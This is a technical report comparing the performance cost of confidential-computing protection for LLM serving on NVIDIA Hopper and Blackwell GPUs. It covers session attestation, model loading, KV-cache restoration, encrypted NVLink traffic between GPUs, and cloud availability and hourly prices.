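NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event, which fits a service that proves its state at startup and then serves all users. A cautious user may want fresh proof in each session that they are connected to the attested machine. Without it, an attacker who has stolen the service's credentials could read the prompt on another machine and relay it to the real service, and the user would get a normal answer without noticing the attack.

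*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense called TLSLatch. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, uses a temporary key for each connection. TLSLatch ties a new attestation report to that key and holds back the user's data until the report passes verification. The team, led from the security company NSFOCUS, tested TLSLatch on Hygon CSV, a Chinese TEE for CPUs, without a GPU.

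The check added 2.9–5.8 milliseconds to a small request on a new connection. Later requests on the same connection don't repeat it. The rate at which the server can accept new connections is a tighter limit. The server generates one report at a time, and each takes 3.4 milliseconds, so it handled only about 270–290 new connections per second.

This attestation capacity is more than enough for one model server. A B300 that produces 3,550 tokens per second, as in one of Yin and Wang's protected runs, completes fewer than four 1,000-token answers per second. Even if every answer needed a new connection, the server would use little more than 1% of the capacity. With one new connection per answer, a gateway for 100 such GPUs would exceed it.

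TLSLatch also has a batch mode, in which one report covers many connections. This raised capacity to about 2,900 requests per second, or 94% of the rate for ordinary TLS. However, with one report every five seconds, the oldest connection in a batch waited 4.4–4.7 seconds on average for its confirmation. By then, the user could already have sent the first prompt to the wrong machine, and the confirmation could only reveal the problem afterward.

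*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports similarly small delays on Amazon's Nitro system. At the 95th percentile, checking the attestation took 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took 4.0 milliseconds. Each step happens once per session. The protected machine ran a gateway that forwarded requests to an outside model, so these measurements also exclude the GPU.

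Schambach and colleagues' result suggests that if each session also required a new GPU report, the user would wait about one second longer for the first token. A provider could avoid most of that delay by checking the GPU at startup and attesting only the VM in each session. The user would then rely on the VM's measured software to refuse a GPU that had failed its check.

### Releasing the key and checking the weights

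Confidential AI, which employs Asad and Grunseid, describes a key broker that runs in its own confidential VM in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The broker sends the key to the serving program only if attestation shows that the right software was started with the right settings.

The company gives no timings. The key is tiny, so releasing it should take little longer than the attestation. Decryption time depends on the size of the model. At the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for encryption on one CPU core, decrypting 60 GB would take about four seconds, although disk encryption may run at a different speed.

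To prove which model it runs, a service must also check the weights. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) tests one safe way to do this on a CPU, in which the program loads the same bytes it has checked, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. Loading took a median of 6.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when the program opened the file in the usual way. With only 12 boots, the difference was within the noise. The result also may not apply to a model of 60 GB or more, for which reading and hashing the files could take much longer.

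### Loading a 120-billion-parameter model

After these checks, the weights still have to reach the GPU. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which has 59 GiB of weights (about 63 GB) in 15 files, and improved the loader in stages. All times in the table were measured with protection on.

| Loader | B300 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default format, eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
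| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Pool prepared in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The two GPUs took almost the same time with the default loader, so the delay came from the software and the path to the GPU. Each stage addresses a different part of it:

- **Eight threads** let the CPU read and prepare several parts of the model at once.
- **fastsafetensors** is a loader that copies large blocks to the GPU and separates them into individual weight arrays there. Fewer copies mean that the server pays the fixed overhead of a confidential copy less often.
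- **A pool of contexts** lets several transfers run at once, because copies within a single context run one after another. The loader then assembles the model with copies inside the GPU, which don't need encryption.
- **Preparing the pool in advance** takes its setup out of the loading time. Creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, destroying them took 3.9, and allocating their buffers took 0.3.

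Reusing the contexts is essential. When the loader created new ones for each file, loading took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. Preparing the contexts early lets the server do other startup work while they are being set up, but it doesn't eliminate the setup time. The 8.4-second result is for a warm run, so a first load from a slow disk could take much longer.

The "34x model-load slowdown" in Yin and Wang's abstract compares the slowest and fastest loaders, both in confidential mode. They don't report loading times with protection off, so their results don't show how much of the 287 seconds is due to protection.

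Encrypted bandwidth can explain only a small part of the loading delay. In a transfer test, one context on the B300 sustained 11.3 GB/s. At that rate, 63 GB would transfer in about 5.6 seconds, but the default loader averaged only 0.22 GB/s. Inefficient reading, preparation and small copies must account for most of the delay, and some of these would also slow an ordinary server.

For an operator, the choice of loader matters more than any other startup step measured here. An extra server using the default loader needs almost five minutes to load this model, which is too slow for a sudden rise in traffic. With the best loader, booting the VM could take longer than loading the weights.

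### Switching between models on one GPU

Providers also have to load models during normal service if they offer more models than their GPUs can hold. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research tested this case by serving three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from one H100, with only one model in GPU memory at a time. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and each answer had 50 tokens.

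The requests followed one of three traffic patterns: irregular arrivals, bursts separated by quiet periods, or a gradual rise and fall. The server queued requests for each model and processed them in batches. The table shows the approximate share of requests the server completed within each time limit.

| Time limit | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
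| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31–41% (0.45 ÷ 1.45 and 0.70 ÷ 1.70). Latency was 20–30% lower without protection, so protection made requests take about 25–43% longer.

Slower loading caused most of the difference. Once a model was in memory, it processed requests at about the same rate with or without protection, and unloading took at most 0.01 seconds. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference because it was often waiting for the next model.

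Scheduling also affected the results. Smaller batches, sized to match the rate of incoming requests, met the time limits most often. Waiting for the most efficient batch size gave higher throughput because the server could do more work before the next switch.

The experiment shows the overhead of frequent switching between models, but this server's operator might have avoided it by keeping all three loaded, since they occupy about 60 GB in total and the H100 has 80 GB. That would have removed the repeated transfers but left less room for large batches. The software also dates from 2024, and a loader like Yin and Wang's could probably reduce that overhead.

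### Restoring the KV cache

A server that runs out of room for the KV cache can offload part of it to CPU memory and copy it back when the user returns. In confidential mode, every transfer requires fresh encryption, even if the data has not changed. *PipeLLM* explains that the server can't save and resend the encrypted copy because an observer could recognize the repeated data and an attacker might be able to replay an old transfer.

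Yin and Wang tested cache restoration with Qwen2.5-3B on a B300. Each returning request needed 1.1 GiB of cache, about 32,000 tokens for this model. Protection raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX PRO 6000, the increase was 43%.

The lower transfer rate explains only part of the increase on the B300. At the rates measured for one context, copying 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds normally and 105 milliseconds with protection. That is a difference of 84 milliseconds, but the measured delay was 530 milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute the delay to competition between the large cache transfers and the small copies that vLLM makes at each decode step.

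A run with asynchronous scheduling turned off supports this explanation. The time to first token fell to 413 milliseconds, only 2% above the unprotected server with its default schedule. The remaining 8-millisecond delay is much shorter than the 84 milliseconds expected from the transfer alone, so the new schedule probably saved time elsewhere or let the transfer overlap with other work. An unprotected run with the same schedule would help settle this, but none was reported. The result shows that scheduling can remove most of the delay in this test, but not that 2% is a typical overhead.

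Another remedy is to move less data. In one test on the RTX PRO 6000, vLLM by default copied gigabytes of cache to the CPU but restored only megabytes. Yin and Wang changed a setting so that the server saved a block only after seeing it twice. This cut the data copied to the CPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. Both runs had protection on, and an ordinary server would probably benefit too. However, the server may have to recompute a conversation it has seen only once.

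Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping both the weights and the KV cache on the GPU. Confidential mode leaves almost as much room for them as usual, reserving only 700 MB on a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory. If the cache doesn't fit, an operator should compare restoring it with recomputing it. Confidential mode slows the transfer much more than it slows prefill computation, so recomputing may be the better choice more often than on an ordinary server.

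Cache restoration could be especially important for agents, although none of these studies tested one. An agent often pauses while a search or a program runs, then continues a long conversation. If a busy server offloads the cache during each pause, the agent has to wait for the server to restore it before continuing. An extra 530 milliseconds per pause would add about 26.5 seconds to a task with 50 tool calls, while an extra 8 milliseconds would add 0.4 seconds. The delay would depend on the model, the length of the conversation and how often the server needed the space.

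## Using several GPUs together

Nearly all the tests so far kept the whole model on one GPU, but the largest models don't fit on one. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 397 GB even at 8 bits each. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so this model needs at least three of them, even before storing any KV cache. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results over NVLink for every token, and confidential mode slows these exchanges too.

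### What the GPUs exchange

The amount of traffic depends on how the operator divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes a partial result for every token. The GPUs then combine their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives each GPU the full sum. Verma and Drean note that an all-reduce follows each of the two main blocks in a layer (attention and feed-forward), so a model with 60 layers needs 120 all-reduces per pass.

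Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU holds different experts, and a token's intermediate result travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back, in an exchange called an all-to-all. Operators often combine expert parallelism with data-parallel attention, in which each GPU keeps a full copy of the attention weights and handles its own share of the requests. This removes the all-reduce after attention.

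The size of an exchange grows with the number of tokens processed at once. Suppose the intermediate result for one token is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 8 KB. Each all-reduce then involves 256 KB in a decode step for 32 requests and 64 MB in the prefill of one 8,192-token prompt. Any fixed delay per exchange therefore matters most in decode, and bandwidth matters most in prefill.

### Whole servers on Hopper, partitions on Blackwell

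Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives a whole server to one confidential VM, so a customer who needs two linked GPUs has to rent eight. According to NVIDIA's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, the mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU HGX servers and supports only one library for communication between GPUs, NVIDIA's own NCCL.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the mode's unencrypted NVLink traffic. It adds that an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode the signals, because NVLink is proprietary.

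Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so several customers can share one set of switches. Yin and Wang found 15 predefined partitions on a B300 server: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. An operator could give one customer four GPUs, another two, and two more one each, but couldn't offer a group of three. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10–20 seconds per customer. The host's Fabric Manager software sets up the partitions, and attestation does not yet cover it.

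| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| Linked GPUs in one confidential VM | 8 | 2, 4 or 8 |
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Switches | Inside the protected area | Outside it, shared by customers |
| Addition inside the switch | Available | Unavailable |

Yin and Wang tested the two-GPU partition most fully. They ran two confidential VMs side by side, and each could access only its own pair of GPUs. Within one VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the rate of a single-context copy from the CPU. With NVLink disabled, NCCL fell back to ordinary network software, which moved data at about 10 MB/s, so a model split across GPUs would be too slow to use if NVLink failed to start. Four-GPU partitions started correctly, but Yin and Wang ran no workload on them, and a software bug on the host blocked their eight-GPU tests. Other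 groups have since run models on all eight GPUs.

### How much slower the links are

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink between four B200s. The losses below come from their raw rates.

| Operation | Protection off | Protection on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% |
| Write by the copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 10.9% |
| Write in both directions | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | 11.2% |
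| Read by a program on the GPU | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18.1% |
| Write by a program on the GPU | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |

The copy rates are well above what a single GPU's links can carry, so they are probably sums over all pairs of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, and say that pipelining hides part of the delay. But the rates they report imply losses of 15.7% for all-reduce and 12.8% for all-to-all, which are no smaller than the loss for plain copies.

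Verma and Drean also found that large transfers on a B300 kept only 89% of their normal bandwidth. A reply in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* is therefore too optimistic in stating that performance will not degrade, on the grounds that the GPU encrypts at or near the speed of the link. On the H200, where NVLink is unencrypted, large transfers kept 94%, so encryption may not be responsible for the whole loss on Blackwell.

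Small exchanges slow down much more in relative terms. Asad and Grunseid found that the median delay for a short write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10–15 microseconds per exchange on the B300 and 9–13 on the H200, for messages of up to 1 MB. They conclude that encryption is not the cause, since Hopper does not encrypt NVLink. They attribute the extra time to a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware, which software could not easily remove.

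A simpler explanation may be that the tests measured mainly the kernel launch that starts each exchange. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to a launch on a single B200, nearly the same as the 11 it added to the short write. If the launch is the cause, a server that records its exchanges in a CUDA graph should avoid most of the delay.

A serving test by Asad and Grunseid supports this. They measured no throughput loss from protection when a 229-billion-parameter model, split across eight B200s, handled one request at a time. The model took 5.8 milliseconds per token without protection, so an extra 10–15 microseconds for each of about 120 exchanges would have added 1.2–1.8 milliseconds and cut throughput by 17–24%. Their server used CUDA graphs and SGLang's own all-reduce code.

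### The loss of addition inside the switch

Normally, NVIDIA's switches can do part of an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its partial result to the switch, which adds the results and sends the total back to every GPU. This relies on multicast. Without multicast, the GPUs pass pieces of the data among themselves and do the additions on their own cores. In the common ring method with eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its data.

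Blackwell's confidential mode turns multicast off. Verma and Drean explain that the switch is now outside the protected area, so it can only be given encrypted numbers, which it can't add. The loss mainly affects tensor parallelism. Expert parallelism sends different data to each GPU, so there is little for the switch to add.

Turning multicast off can also disable fused kernels, which combine several operations in one GPU function. Some fused kernels reserve memory for multicast and won't run without it, even if they hardly use it, so the server falls back to slower separate kernels. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, reports that fusing the last part of the expert computation with the all-reduce and the normalization that follows raised performance by more than 10% on an unprotected server running a very large Qwen model. NVIDIA has changed a similar kernel in SGLang to use ordinary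 shared GPU memory, so it also runs in confidential mode.

### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight and four GPUs

The 229-billion-parameter model is MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion parameters per token. Asad and Grunseid compressed its weights to 4 bits and served it with a version of SGLang that includes the worker-thread fix. They ran each mode five times in two separate sessions, with 32 requests at once, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. On eight GPUs, median throughput fell 3.6% in one session (from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second) and 2.8% in the other (from 2,582 to 2,510). On four GPUs, it fell 1.5% (from 2,458 to 2,420).

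For an operator, the more useful result is that the extra four GPUs helped little. With protection on, a single group of eight produced 3,943 tokens per second with 64 requests, while two groups of four, each serving 32 requests, would produce about 4,840. The smaller groups would also produce more without protection, at about 4,920 against 4,170, so splitting the GPUs is good practice either way.

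Short answers raised the loss on eight GPUs to 14.4%. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the delay from encrypting the large all-reduces in prefill, which is spread over few decode steps when the answer is short. This explanation can be tested by converting their throughput figures into time. The last column shows how much longer 32 requests took with protection on.

| Prompt / answer (tokens) | Protection off (tokens/s) | Protection on (tokens/s) | Loss | Added time |
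|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 / 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 1,024 / 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 1,024 / 2,048 (median of five) | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,413 | 2,320 | 3.9% | 0.55 s |

The added time hardly depends on the length of the answer, so Asad and Grunseid are right that the delay occurs once per request. It is about 25 milliseconds per request. If encrypted prefill traffic were the cause, the delay should have grown when prompts became four times as long, but it did not. A test with prompts of 32,768 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 16 requests at once provides stronger evidence. A delay proportional to prompt length would have added about 13 seconds to a run of 28 seconds, but the measured throughput was 0.4% higher with protection on.

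The all-reduce traffic is also too small to explain the observed difference of 0.8 seconds or more. For a model of roughly the size assumed earlier (8 KB per token and 120 exchanges), 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens involve about 32 GB of all-reduces. At the measured rates, these take 0.17 seconds without protection and 0.21 seconds with it, a difference of 0.04 seconds.

Kernel launches are a more likely cause. In a confidential VM with eight B200s, each launch took about 31 microseconds, and roughly 900 launches per prompt would account for the 25 milliseconds. However, SGLang's piecewise CUDA graphs should have removed many of these launches, and nobody has counted how many remain.

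Whatever its cause, a fixed delay per request also explains how the loss changed with concurrency. If an unprotected server completes *r* requests per second and protection adds *d* seconds to each, then:

throughput loss = (*r* × *d*) ÷ (1 + *r* × *d*)

With *d* at 0.025 seconds, the formula gives these results for answers of 2,048 tokens:

| Requests at once | Requests completed per second | Calculated loss | Measured loss |
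|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.2% | −2.4% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1.1% | −0.4% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 32 | 1.26 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 2.04 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 128 | 2.95 | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in these single runs at about two percentage points, and most of the calculated losses are within that distance of the measured ones. They instead attribute the rise to the growing volume of encrypted traffic. Both explanations fit this table, but only the fixed delay also fits the results for long prompts.

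### Long prompts under two different splits

Asad and Grunseid also varied the prompt length in two tests that split models across GPUs differently. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for attention. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs with data-parallel attention and expert parallelism, but no tensor parallelism. In both tests, the added times are again for 32 simultaneous requests, with 256-token answers.

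| Prompt (tokens) | MiniMax: loss | MiniMax: added time | Qwen: loss | Qwen: added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

For Qwen, the added time stayed around one second while the normal running time rose from 9 to 42 seconds, so the percentage overhead fell. For MiniMax, the added time quadrupled. Asad and Grunseid conclude that operators should avoid tensor parallelism for long prompts, because it makes the GPUs exchange more encrypted data as the prompt grows.

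The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the model, its precision and the number of GPUs all changed along with the split. The result also conflicts with the earlier MiniMax result, which showed no performance loss with 32k prompts under an eight-way tensor split, even though that split should have produced at least as much traffic. However, the earlier test had longer answers and fewer requests, and it used two optimizations, overlap and piecewise graphs, that Asad and Grunseid turned off here. Running one model under both splits with the same settings would show how much the split matters.

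### Qwen3.5-397B in NVIDIA's test

NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a B300 server, also with an adapted version of SGLang. All answers had 1,024 tokens. The table shows the throughput loss.

| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

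NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance holds for only two of these 14 combinations. The average loss is 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. These losses are still small for such a large model and agree reasonably well with the MiniMax results.

NVIDIA notes that its unprotected baseline ran without `--enable-symm-mem`, an SGLang option for symmetric memory. With this option, each GPU sets aside matching buffers that the others can access directly, which speeds up all-reduces and can use multicast. The option is off by default, so the baseline appears to be no slower than an unprotected SGLang server with default settings, but it may well be slower than a carefully tuned one. NVIDIA doesn't say how it split the model and gives no result with the option on, so the size of the difference is unknown. If symmetric memory made the unprotected server 5% faster and did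 nothing for the protected one, the losses would rise from 1.0–7.5% to 5.7–11.9%.

An AI-written news item, gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, reports a far larger effect, a 61% drop on SGLang with the same model, and attributes it to the missing multicast. It cites a ticket filed by Verda, a cloud company, but gives no hardware, settings or definition of the percentage. The figure is unconfirmed until someone publishes the test behind it. The item also describes the loss as unfixable in software, although NVIDIA's rewritten kernel already avoids part of it.

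The MiniMax tests are some evidence that lacking multicast does not slow adapted software much. Asad and Grunseid say the only difference in how their protected server performed the all-reduce was that it used memory without multicast. Their unprotected server therefore seems to have had multicast available, yet it was only about 3% faster.

### Kimi K2.6 with unmodified vLLM

Tinfoil's results look very different. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM 0.21.0, which has none of the changes for confidential mode. They published two series of tests.

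| Series | Requests at once | Loss with 8-way tensor split | Loss with 4-way tensor split |
|---|---|---|---|
| By load | 1, short prompts | 48% | not tested |
| By load | 4, short prompts | 48% | not tested |
| By load | 16, long prompts | 37% | not tested |
| By load | 32, long prompts | 30% | not tested |
| By split | 1 | 54% | 41% |
| By split | 4 | 57% | 36% |
| By split | 128 | 32% | 27% |

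The two series disagree by up to nine percentage points for the same number of requests, and Verma and Drean don't explain why. The pattern is clearer than the exact values. The loss was greatest with few requests, and the split across fewer GPUs always lost less. Verma and Drean recommend two groups of four GPUs over one group of eight when response time matters, which matches the calculation for MiniMax.

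Software is probably the main reason Kimi lost ten times as much as MiniMax. Unmodified vLLM loses time to blocked copies and slow launches at every decode step, and these delays matter most when the server is nearly empty. The adapted SGLang server removed most of the per-step delay, and the remaining delay occurred once per request, so its loss rose with concurrency while vLLM's fell.

Verma and Drean's other tests support this, because the adapted TensorRT-LLM also reduced the overhead to about 1% for models larger than Gemma. The number of GPUs a model is split across matters less than the software, changing the overhead by 5 to 21 percentage points in the Kimi tests. However, all these comparisons involve different models or programs, and no one has published results for a single large model on vLLM with and without the fixes.

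An operator who installs unmodified vLLM on an eight-GPU Blackwell server should therefore expect to lose about 30% of its capacity at high load, and around half with only a few users. With adapted software and answers of a thousand tokens or more, the operator can reasonably expect to lose 2–8%. For an agent that makes many calls with short answers, the loss would be closer to the 14% seen with MiniMax.

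### Connecting several machines

Large providers often spread one model over more than eight GPUs. Many also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up other users' answers. The prefill machine computes the KV cache and sends it to the decode machine. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) describes such a setup without confidential computing, on a rack of 72 linked GPUs. The setup processed 26,000 prompt tokens and produced 13,000 answer tokens per second per GPU when serving DeepSeek R1.

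These systems normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, passing through the encrypted bounce buffer at both ends. No study in this report, including theirs, has measured the effect on serving.

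The only available transfer rates come from older work cited in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), in which confidential H100 machines exchanged data at 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s for ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues measured almost the same slow rate, 3.03 GB/s, between an H100 and its CPU, so the bounce buffer was probably the limit. Blackwell machines might do better because they copy at about 10 GB/s. The operator must also protect the network, and the ETH researchers cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common way to encrypt network traffic.

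How much this matters depends on what crosses the network. In Yin and Wang's test, a small model's cache for 32,000 tokens took up 1.1 GiB. Sending that once would take 0.03 seconds at 40 GB/s and 0.4 seconds at 3 GB/s. A user waiting for a long answer might accept the extra delay, so prefill and decode can still run on separate machines, especially if the server sends each layer's cache while it computes the next.

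With tensor parallelism across machines, 120 exchanges of 256 KB would add at least 10 milliseconds to every decode step at 3 GB/s, even if each exchange crossed the network only once. At 40 GB/s, they would take 0.8 milliseconds. For now, a confidential model that needs fast responses should fit within one eight-GPU server.

NVIDIA's next generation may raise that limit by linking more GPUs directly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises confidential computing across all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at nearly unencrypted speed, but gives no measurements. Similar promises about NVLink on Blackwell omitted an 11–18% loss of bandwidth and the loss of multicast. Traffic between racks would still need a network card that can exchange data directly with a confidential VM, which is one of the aims of TEE-I/O.

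## Cloud availability, prices and cost per token

Most of the multi-GPU results so far come from eight-GPU Blackwell servers, which the large clouds do not yet list as confidential machines. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found NVIDIA's confidential mode in production only on H100s at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A year later, Google had added a cheaper Blackwell card, but every confidential GPU machine the two companies listed still had a single GPU.

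### Confidential GPU machines for rent in 2026

The table combines documentation from Microsoft (March 2026), Google Cloud (*Supported configurations*, September), Amazon Web Services (June), Oracle (*Confidential Computing*, January) and Spheron, a smaller cloud provider that sells confidential GPUs.

| Provider | Machine | GPU | Locations | Terms | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | NCC40ads H100 v5 | One H100, 94 GB | East US 2, Central US, South Central US, West Europe | General release | Live migration, resizing, accelerated networking |
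| Google Cloud | a3-highgpu-1g | One H100, 80 GB | 3 zones (Iowa, Ohio, Netherlands) | General release | Live migration, reservations, multi-machine clusters |
| Google Cloud | g4-standard-48 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 36 zones in 19 regions | Listed without a preview label | Live migration, multi-machine clusters |
| AWS | None listed with NVIDIA's confidential mode | – | – | – | – |
| Oracle | None listed; CPU machines only | – | – | – | – |
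| Spheron | H200 and B200 servers | Number not given | Not given | Reserved contracts only | On-demand rental |

Microsoft announced Azure's confidential H100 VMs in two regions at general release, and price listings now show four. Confidential VMs without a GPU are much more widely available, with Microsoft's AMD-based ones in 57 regions as of June 2026. Microsoft says it will work with hardware partners on multi-GPU confidential computing but gives no date.

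Google's H100 machine, the A3, is still offered in only the three zones that Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* named when it announced the general release. Only the G4 machine is available in many more zones, and its CPU protection is weaker. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, the A3 uses Intel TDX and the G4 uses AMD SEV. SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, encrypts the VM's memory but lacks the integrity protection that stops a malicious hypervisor from restoring old memory contents or swapping one page for another. The two machines are therefore not equivalent for a customer whose threat model includes the cloud operator.

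Every GPU in the Azure and Google rows has less than 100 GB of memory. GPT-OSS-120B, with about 63 GB of weights, fits on any of them, but MiniMax-M2.7 doesn't, because its weights take up about 115 GB even at 4 bits each. Customers also can't combine several machines at a reasonable speed, because Google excludes confidential GPU machines from multi-machine clusters and Azure's lack accelerated networking. Customers are limited to one GPU even though NVIDIA's hardware supports confidential VMs with eight H100s or H200s. Google rents an ordinary machine with eight H100s but lists only the one-GPU version as confidential.

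### Getting hold of a machine

Even a listed machine may be hard to obtain. Azure customers may have to request a higher quota, the maximum they are allowed to rent. Microsoft warns that quotas are "credit limits, not capacity guarantees", so an approved request doesn't ensure that a machine is available. Google doesn't let customers reserve its confidential H100s in advance.

Customers of Google's managed version of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, have had even fewer options. In July 2025, Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* listed only three kinds of capacity for them, all temporary: spot and preemptible machines, which Google can take back at any time, and flex-start machines, for which customers wait in a queue. None suits a service that must answer users around the clock.

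A user in the Google forum thread *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked* reports getting an error about a missing "experiment flag" despite having the quota, the right machine type and a supported region. The user calls the machine a preview feature, so the problem may predate the general release.

Spheron offers newer GPUs, but its on-demand machines run with confidential mode off. The data center turns it on in the firmware only when it sets up a reservation, so a team can't rent a B200 there by the hour to measure its own throughput loss before signing a contract.

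### AWS and Oracle

AWS instead relies on Nitro, its own combination of circuit boards, security chip and hypervisor. AWS says that with Nitro, its staff have no way to read a customer's machine or the data sent to a GPU. The protection is always on and needs no changes to the customer's code. In September 2025, AWS added attestation for its EC2 virtual machines, including those with GPUs, so customers can now check that a machine started from an approved software image (AWS, 2025).

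AWS both operates the machine and designed the hardware that produces the attestation evidence, whereas at Azure and Google, chipmakers that do not run the cloud vouch for the CPU and GPU. To reassure customers, AWS has written the restrictions on its staff into its service terms. AWS (2026) also cites a 2023 outside review of Nitro's security claims and a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, whose isolation of VMs it has verified mathematically. These are serious assurances against a rogue employee, but they help less if the customer is worried about AWS itself, or about a government that could compel AWS to change its system.

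The AWS approach should avoid the performance losses described in earlier sections, because those come from NVIDIA's confidential mode and the confidential VM beneath it. It also covers many GPUs. In a keynote on December 1, 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said that AWS had built the world's largest fleet of NVIDIA GPUs and would deploy 2 million more within two years, and he named Nitro's security as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). A customer who insists on attestation signed by NVIDIA therefore cannot use what may be the largest supply of GPUs.

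Oracle's cloud offers confidential computing in eight regions, only on CPU-only machines with AMD processors. Ubuntu's *Enable confidential computing* described the same two AMD technologies on Oracle's cloud in August 2026. Oracle has also published instructions for running B200s in confidential mode under its version of Linux, but they are for people who control the physical host, such as companies with their own servers, rather than customers renting from Oracle's cloud.

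### Hourly prices

Comparing a confidential machine with an ordinary one that has the same GPU, region and purchase terms shows most clearly what a cloud charges for protection. Azure offers both kinds with the same H100, 40 virtual CPUs and 320 GiB of memory.

In the East US 2 region, the confidential and ordinary machines cost the same. *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a listing on the price-tracking site CloudPrice, gives $6.98 an hour for the confidential machine in November 2026, and CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* gives $6.98 for the ordinary one. In South Central US, the confidential machine is cheaper, at $7.89 an hour, compared with $8.38 for the ordinary one in CloudOptimo's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*. In West Europe, the confidential machine costs $8.90 an hour, according to CloudOptimo's *VM Type*.

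Listed prices for a one-year commitment also show no surcharge for the confidential machine. Cloud Mercato lists it in East US 2 at $45,859 a year, or $5.235 an hour. Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* lists the same hourly rate for the ordinary machine in East US, which has the same on-demand price as East US 2.

Google charges extra. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists separate hourly surcharges for the GPU, each virtual CPU and each gibibyte of memory. For the a3-highgpu-1g, which has 26 virtual CPUs and 234 GB of memory, they add up as follows:

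| Item | On demand | Spot | Flex-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | $0.980 | $0.392 | $0.457 |
| 26 virtual CPUs | $0.066 | $0.027 | $0.031 |
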